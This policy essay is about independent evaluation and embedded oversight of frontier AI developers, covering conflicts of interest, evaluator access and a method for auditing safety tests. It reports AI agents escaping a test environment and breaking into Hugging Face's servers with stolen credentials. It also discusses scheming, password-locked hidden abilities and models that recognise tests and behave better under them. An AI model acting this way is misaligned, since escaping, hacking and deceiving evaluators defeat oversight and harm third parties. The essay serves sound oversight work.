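People involved with the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, their standard for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 4, 2025, and notes that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shareholdings and staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it.

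The reply did not satisfy Bak-Coleman, who went through the standard and found several conflicts that the checklist would miss (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026).

The clearest gap in the checklist is that it covers people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left or are about to join. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Someone who had recently left OpenAI for METR also worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention this.

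These cases are less damning than they first appear. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. The resulting estimate was also awkward for Anthropic because it came close to a threshold. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers both cases. Still, the checklist alone would have given readers the wrong impression. A simple fix is to add questions about the past four years and about any job under discussion.

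The standard also restricts competitors less than the developer under evaluation. An evaluator must disclose a competitor's stake in it, but the rule against financial control applies only to the developer. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

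Goodfire has had dealings with OpenAI too. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire may do excellent work under these conditions, but an outsider would struggle to tell which company it had more reason to please.

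When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman cites this rule as a stricter standard than AEF-1. It would suit AI, where excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI lab would leave few people who understand how these labs work.

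Other conflicts of interest are harder to write rules for. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 doesn't require anyone to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies, and that no checklist can stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will give it access again.

### After an unwelcome finding

That worry is realistic even for an evaluator that takes no money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has to judge OpenAI's evaluations while hoping for wider access to them. Transluce may well be blunt anyway, but OpenAI could discourage bluntness without making threats, because it could let the plans lapse.

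A company can also act against its own employees who deal with reviewers. Even the suspicion of this can be damaging, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

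About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, in breach of its policies, and had broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

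The researchers gave a different account in a letter of October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason for his firing was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove on request. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its latest model.

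The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual cases. But OpenAI has not contradicted Korbak with specifics. If his account is accurate, the company punished an employee over contact with a reviewer it had invited in.

The dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more to a review body than the facts of the case. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak up. An employee who has read about the dismissals but doesn't know what the offence was has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November.

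A company and its reviewers could avoid much of this by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, which employees may speak to the reviewers and what they may share. The company could also be required to explain its reasons to a committee of directors before disciplining any of those employees over contact with the reviewers. This would protect the company's secrets while making the limits clear to staff.

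### Weakening the company's hold

Several proposals would prevent individual companies from controlling the funding for their own reviewers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too unpredictable and too small to support the work. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

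Cost should not be an obstacle. Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to about $200 million a year, far more than the cost of even the most demanding audits Brundage and colleagues proposed. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies under review, and although a pool would stop any one of them from cutting off an evaluator, they could still do so together. A levy would work better if a formula fixed each company's contribution and the companies had no vote on who received the money.

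Public funding would avoid that problem, but a government that pays for reviews can also cut the budget or pressure the reviewers for political reasons. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent and eroded their role as neutral technical overseers. It proposes a mixed system in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor reviews which company. The weakness is that a company expecting a bad audit could stay out unless the law or its customers gave it a reason to join.

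Assignment by a third party is the part of that proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. There are too few evaluators for a pure lottery, so the clearinghouse would have to match specialities to the job and rotate organisations when it could. The company could object on grounds of security or conflict of interest, but it could not veto the choice. Companies could move in this direction without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves the choice of outside reviewers, and Anthropic could let the trust choose them.

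Accreditation would enlarge the pool of reviewers only if its requirements were realistic. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence to expect of people who evaluate the riskiest models. Qualifications and independence can conflict, because the most direct way to learn how a leading laboratory works is to work in one.

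Cooling-off periods raise the same difficulty. They bar people who have left a company from evaluating it, or people who have evaluated it from working there, for a fixed time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols. A four-year ban, matching the period PNAS uses for disclosure, would rule out many of the best-qualified people. A more practical rule might require disclosure for four years, bar people from judging a former employer for one, and let them answer technical questions in the meantime. The ban on joining the company afterwards should be stricter, because the hope of a job can influence a review while it is under way.

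Reviewers also need protection from lawsuits. Stanford HAI reported that experts at a workshop with MIT and Princeton called for legal protections for outside evaluators. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) had proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. An invited reviewer's contract can include a similar promise and require the company to pay the legal costs if it sues and loses. Otherwise, a small nonprofit could run out of money defending an accurate report.

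Even if a company cannot sue its reviewers, it can decline to renew their contract. The best protection is probably a fixed term of several years, with the money set aside at the start and an outside body deciding on renewal. The company could still end the contract early for a breach of security or confidentiality, but only after proving the breach to someone outside the company.

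## What reviewers need to see

Even independent reviewers can judge only the evidence the company lets them see. With a customer's account, they can find out whether a model answers dangerous questions, but not whether it tried to cheat during training or whether the company left its worst test results out of the system card. Each further kind of access lets them check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

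| What reviewers can see | A claim they cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The public model | The product refuses to help customers make weapons |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability and is not just refusing to use it |
| The raw text of the model's reasoning | The model behaved well without suspecting a test |
| Copies saved during training, and training logs | Training did not reward the model for deceiving people |
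| The company's own test results and transcripts | The published scores are right, and the company left out no bad ones |
| Internal documents and monitoring records | The company monitors all the AI agents that its staff use |
| Staff | The company does what its documents describe |

The order is rough, and companies do not always follow it. A company may show reviewers confidential documents long before it gives them access to a model in training.

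### Why questioning the model is not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in their 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. They can find failures this way, but they have to guess which questions will produce them. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal calculations, which lets them use a program to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also train the model further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

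Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. A reviewer who gives it 1,000 test tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage. But if the company's staff gave the same model a million tasks last month, the records should contain about 100 cases. The reviewer would do better to search those records than to run more tests, provided the sabotage left some trace in them.

Developers have since granted some of the access Casper and colleagues asked for. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used the models through an interface, so OpenAI did not have to hand over a copy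 of either.

Raw reasoning has become much more important since 2024. The leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies generally hide the full text from customers. That text may include passages about whether to cheat or whether the model is being tested. When Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. Reviewers who saw only Argon's actions would have had no reason to doubt the improvement on those grounds.

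A model that expects people to read its reasoning may leave things out of it. Argon sometimes wrote its reasoning as if it had an audience, at one point greeting the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo argues in *All Governances Papers*, a collection of its policy work, that outside evaluators need white-box access as well, because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless in all of them.

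Reviewers also need enough time to use what they get. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo had three days with a near-final version and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. Three days is enough to run prepared tests in six simulated environments, as Apollo did, but leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

### What only the company's records and staff can show

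Some claims about a model concern its history, so no test of the finished version can settle them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer should be able to make about scheming, which means that a model covertly works against its developers. Each calls for different evidence:

- **Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.** Reviewers need to know what the training rewarded, and need copies of the model from several stages to see when its behaviour changed.
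- **Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.** They need the model, good tools and time, along with the company's own results.
- **The model never attempted it while staff were using it.** They need records of internal use.
- **The company would notice the reasoning behind an attempt.** They need the raw reasoning and the monitoring systems, so that they can try to get something past them.

Only the second claim resembles an ordinary safety evaluation. Apollo Research says the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before a test of the finished model could have caught it.

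Documents and conversations provide another kind of evidence. For its review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR received existing internal papers and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Interviews let the reviewer ask follow-up questions immediately, whereas a company can take its time over a written answer and have its lawyers revise it. Employees also know things that nobody thought to write down, such as which test the team stopped trusting or which group of agents the monitors do not cover.

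Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Reviewers who can request only documents they already know about will tend to miss the same things as the company.

### The promises of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked from a distance and for short periods. This looked inadequate once details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished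 models. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did, and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day, also using the words "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum wrote in its open letter that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators.

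The phrase was vague, because a new sales recruit and the head of safety are both employees but can open very different files. Six days later, the Forum tried to settle the meaning by asking for the access that senior risk staff have. OpenAI then published its own terms on September 22. They consisted of four priority areas and seven principles, one of which gave the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

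Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also made a weaker promise, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An ordinary testing contract might satisfy it. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may well have kept its promise under the Accord, but that does not show whether it has kept Altman's pledge.

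### What Anthropic and OpenAI delivered

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help rivals or malicious users. METR would see the material and report its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the METR staff received company equipment and a place to work.

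OpenAI's programme followed on November 16. It divides the work among four organisations, each with its own subject and terms.

| Programme | Time and people | What the reviewers see | Limits and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 15; Amodei's pledge was for ongoing access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment team | The access rests on Anthropic's voluntary commitment |
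| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, on site | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; documents on the safety argument | OpenAI decides on requests for more and approves each person |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees who are not on an approved list |
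| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | For the first, one very large training run: saved copies of the model, its attempts at tasks and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who specialise in the inner workings of models | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety |

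The main difference is who decides what is relevant. METR's staff at Anthropic can explore the tools that the company's own risk team uses and may find something they did not expect. Most of the assessors at OpenAI start with an agreed set of materials and have to ask for anything else. That works when they know what is missing, but they are unlikely to request records of an incident that nobody has mentioned.

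Narrow access can still be valuable. METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can choose its own searches and experiments within that run, which may well reveal more than a brief review of the whole company would. But METR will learn little from the results about the next run or what staff do with the model afterwards.

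Von Arx, a critic of the programme, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Transluce, one of the assessors, had described the gap between pledge and programme three days before OpenAI's announcement, writing that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

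OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. The access is deep compared with three days of testing before a launch, and no law required OpenAI to offer it.

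Even generous access does not guarantee a clear answer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early product of the Anthropic arrangement, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it. Outsiders could not have established the researchers' uncertainty from a system card. The access was therefore a modest success on Anthropic's own terms, because the company had said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what it understands itself.

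Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### The dispute over Apollo's pilot

Apollo Research openly accepted limited access for its work inside OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo also said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

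In early December 2026, Apollo complained that it was getting less than even those terms allowed. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

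Chen's wording suggests that more access might have followed, and OpenAI's November announcement promised its list of materials only for the first stage. But that list included public and unreleased models, checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with offering access to one part of one model's training, even as a beginning. The public statements do not settle whether OpenAI cut back its offer, as Meinke's account implies, or Apollo mistook an opening proposal for the final one, as Chen's implies.

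With access to only one part of one model's training, Apollo could perhaps say whether that part encouraged subversion, but not whether models had attempted subversion while staff were using them, which is one of the four claims it set out to check. Nightingale reached a similar view in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". A report on such a narrow subject could still be accurate, but readers might take it for a verdict on OpenAI's models in general.

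OpenAI has good reason to be cautious. Training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company may worry about what could reach the other by accident. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. In two security incidents that METR disclosed in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

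These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. They justify making reviewers work on company devices in a company office, where they can read material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues proposed safeguards of this kind in 2024, and OpenAI already provides devices and desks to Transluce. The risk of a leak also gives OpenAI some reason to keep reviewers out of Slack, where staff discuss unreleased products and their own health, among other things. A company could instead let reviewers search the channels that deal with safety, or have a lawyer remove private messages first. But security is not a good reason to stop a reviewer who is already cleared to see one part of a model's training from seeing another, unless the second part is much more sensitive.

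Calling the programme a first phase is also reasonable, up to a point. Both sides need to learn how to run it, and a small pilot limits the damage if something goes wrong. But developers release new models so quickly that an argument about scope can take up much of the time when the findings would be useful.

A better contract would prevent much of this. It should list the claims that the reviewers will assess and, next to each one, the materials they need. If the company later withholds something, everybody can see which claim must be dropped. The contract should also set a deadline of a few days for the company to answer a request, and name someone outside management to settle disagreements. Transluce's terms include part of this, in the form of a process for disputes. A dispute goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's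 board. If that fails, Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Other industries have had outsiders working on their premises for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors to plants in the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. They work for the government but have offices at the plant. A federal regulation has long required the operator to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, provided they show identification and follow security and radiation rules. The operator may not warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to.

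Precedent therefore gives "employee-like access" a fairly exact meaning. A plant manager cannot limit this year's inspection to one part of one reactor or choose which workers inspectors may talk to. Examiners at national banks have similar powers. They can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and teams of them work on site all year at the largest banks.

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the daily work but leaves out the source of the supervisors' authority. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take back. That is right legally but may be too harsh in practice, since Anthropic would attract a lot of bad publicity if it threw METR out. But a company can also reduce access a little at a time, as Apollo believes OpenAI has done, and each small cut would draw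 less attention than an expulsion.

A government could give evaluators a right of entry without employing them. This would partly answer OpenAI's argument, which Faisal reports, that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators on December 15, 2026. A legal right to see what they ask for would help evaluators more than extra money, because money would not have helped Apollo in December.

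Resident inspectors can miss serious problems even when the law gives them access. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the plant with the right to see the evidence, but nobody recognised in time what it meant.

Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His confidential 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks. One person told him they had seen this "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

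Regulators try to limit the problem by rotating staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has generally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and bank regulators usually reassign the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. American law also bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from taking a job with a bank they recently supervised.

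AI evaluators may need shorter postings. Many already know the people they are assessing. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But a newcomer may need months to understand a large company's systems, so replacing the whole team at once would lose much of what it had learned. An evaluation organisation could replace half of an embedded team each year and ask colleagues who never work at the company to question the team's conclusions. If Beim's witness was right about the three weeks, those colleagues should start during the first month.

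## Checking a safety evaluation step by step

Reviewers who have obtained the evidence still have to decide whether it supports the company's conclusion. The eight steps below start with the company's claim and end with its decision. Following them in order saves effort, because a precise margin of error is no use if the test measures the wrong thing.

| Step | What to request | What a failure looks like |
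|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and the decision it supports | The claim in one sentence, the decision that depends on it, and who might cause the harm | The claim is broader than anything the company tested |
| 2. Check that the test fits the danger | A definition of the ability or behaviour, the test tasks, and human experts' scores | People who could do the real thing would fail the test, or people who could not would pass it |
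| 3. Check the elicitation | Prompts, tools, time limits, the number of refusals, and a record of every change | The score was still rising when the testers stopped |
| 4. Look for leaked items and recognised tests | A search of the training data for test items, the model's raw reasoning, and results on new and more realistic tasks | The model does much better, or behaves much better, on the original tasks than on the new ones |
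| 5. Audit the scoring | The scoring instructions, people's own marks for a sample of runs, and transcripts that the grader passed as harmless | The grader misses harmful cases, or nobody has checked whether it does |
| 6. Compute the uncertainty | Raw counts, the number of different tasks, and the number of runs of each | The company claims that a harm is very rare after a few hundred clean runs |
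| 7. Check that the threshold came first | Dated records of the threshold and of the rules for applying it | The company chose the threshold, or the way of counting, after seeing the results |
| 8. Ask what result would have changed the decision | The decision memo, and the results that would have led to a different decision | Every possible result leads to release |

Official guidance covers only part of the work of checking a safety evaluation. In January 2026, NIST, the US government's measurement agency, introduced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Six months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. Both guides focus on tests that a computer can run and mark.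 The network's guide does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, all of which safety reviewers have to deal with.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A developer wants to sell an AI agent that maintains companies' computer networks, and it plans to release the agent with its standard safeguards. It offers two results in support:

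- The agent did 300 different maintenance jobs on a simulated network. Staff read every transcript and found no harmful act, such as deleting data or switching off security monitoring.
- Staff told the agent to break into 100 practice networks, with one attempt at each. It got into 35. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at a success rate of 50%.

The developer concludes that the agent is "safe to release".

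### Turning the conclusion into a claim

No test could contradict a statement as loose as "safe to release". Reviewers should ask for claims that a result could prove wrong, and write next to each one the decision that depends on it. Suppose the developer settles on two:

1. In ordinary maintenance work, the agent commits a harmful act in fewer than 1 in 1,000 jobs.
2. An attacker without hacking skills could not use the agent to break into a typical company's network more than half the time.

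The first claim is about what the agent tends to do, so the test conditions should resemble ordinary use. The second is about what the agent can do, so the testers should try as hard as a determined attacker would. A company that tested both under ordinary conditions would probably underestimate the danger of misuse.

A claim about misuse should also describe the attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, in which developers name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability the attacker would need from the model. Its sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. This detail lets reviewers judge whether the testers had at least the skills and budget of the attackers they stood in for.

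### Whether the test fits the danger

Even published tests often have weak construct validity, meaning that they don't reliably measure what they are meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most of the benchmarks were not safety tests, and the review stopped at 2024, so the figures do not describe what leading developers do today. But they are a good reason not to accept a test just because it appeared at a respected conference.

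Bean and colleagues describe how a benchmark's questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to overlook. If a mathematics benchmark reuses questions from an exam that students sit without calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a high score is poor evidence that the model can handle harder ones. A benchmark can also measure something irrelevant. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for its layout. In a test of a dangerous ability, losing marks this way would make the model look safer than it is.

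Reviewers should also ask whether the test is easier or harder than the real task. If it is easier, a very low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a high score proves little. If it is harder, a high score is strong evidence of danger, but a low score doesn't show that the model is safe.

A test that is too easy can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model chose one answer to each question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared this with results from the test's designers, who required the model to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. From OpenAI's result alone, readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

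In the invented example, nobody was defending the practice networks, so they were easier to break into than real ones. A score of 2 out of 100 would therefore have been reassuring, but 35 is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same networks. If professional security testers got into only 40 of the networks, the agent would be close to expert level.

The 300 maintenance jobs have a different fault. An agent might be most likely to switch off security monitoring when the monitoring stops it from finishing a job, but in the simulation nothing ever obstructed the agent. The reviewers should ask for jobs in which the monitoring obstructs the agent's work.

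### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A developer's measurement of what a model can do is only a lower bound, set by the developer's own prompts, tools and training (*Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that when an academic paper makes a claim about a model's abilities without describing how they were elicited, the claim applies only to the set-up tested.

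A tester who uses only prompts could miss an ability that a model has. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back. In another experiment, prompts recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task one model's ability appeared only after further training. Researchers hid these abilities on purpose, so the results do not show that ordinary models have hidden abilities.

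Evaluators should put as much effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's capabilities, as likely attackers could manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies on this. One policy scored 75% because it listed its elicitation techniques and tied the effort to attackers' resources. It lost marks for not explaining its assumptions about those resources or how much computing power went into further training.

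The most useful record to request is a log of every change to the test, with the reason for the change and its effect on the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping one. Suppose the log for the invented agent shows 20 break-ins with basic tools, 28 with better ones and 35 with the best the staff had time to build. The score was still rising, so a patient attacker would probably do better than 35. The reviewers should also read the transcripts of the 65 failures to count how often the agent refused or ran out of time.

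Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if testers adjust their prompts so closely to one set of tasks that the model scores better on them than it would on others. A final run on tasks that nobody used while adjusting the prompts would expose this.

### Leaked answers and recognised tests

A model's training data may have included the test's questions or answers, in which case the model can repeat them without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It has the opposite effect in a test of good behaviour, because the model may have learned how to act in those scenarios and not in others.

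Reviewers can search the training data for test items, but a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases. Writing new items of the same difficulty and comparing the scores is more reliable. Keeping test items private also helps. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme in 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme starts with models that handle images as well as text, so it does not yet help with a case like the network agent.

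A model can also recognise a test it has never seen. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose study Li and colleagues built on, found a best score of 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

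These figures measure whether a model can spot a test when asked. They do not show that it would notice unprompted or behave differently if it did. The method also relies on honest answers, and a model could hide its awareness by giving wrong ones.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognises a test without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple program reading six models' internal calculations could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Li and colleagues report that other researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or suppressing such signals. A review body with white-box access can therefore run a safety test twice, once normally and once with the signal suppressed. If the model behaves worse the second time, the first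 result was probably too favourable.

Without that access, the best check is to make the test more realistic. In the invented example, the 300 jobs ran on a network where machines had names like "test-01" and the fictional employees never sent an email. The agent's raw reasoning might show whether it noticed these signs, but if it didn't mention them, that would prove little. The reviewers therefore ask the developer to repeat the exercise with 2,000 jobs rebuilt from customers' maintenance records, including some jobs with obstacles.

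### Auditing the scores

Reading 2,000 long transcripts would take weeks, so the developer has a second AI model grade them. The grader flags 30 as harmful, or 1.5%. This figure must be corrected to estimate how often the agent did harm, because the grader flags some harmless runs and misses some harmful ones. Its specificity is the share of harmless runs it passes, and its sensitivity is the share of harmful runs it flags.

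Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)**

Suppose the specificity is 99.5%. The result then depends heavily on the sensitivity:

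- If the grader catches 60% of harmful runs, the true rate is (0.015 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.995 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.010 ÷ 0.595, or about 1.7%.
- If it catches 30%, the true rate is 0.010 ÷ 0.295, or about 3.4%.

The same calculation can be done with counts of runs. With a specificity of 99.5%, about 10 of the 30 flags are false alarms and 20 are real. If those 20 are 60% of the harmful runs, about 34 of the 2,000 runs were harmful. If they are 30%, about 68 were. The developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would mean fewer than 2.

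Small errors in the specificity also matter when harm is rare. If it were 98.5% instead of 99.5%, the formula would give a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 30 flags. Reviewers can find out how many are false alarms by reading the 30 flagged transcripts.

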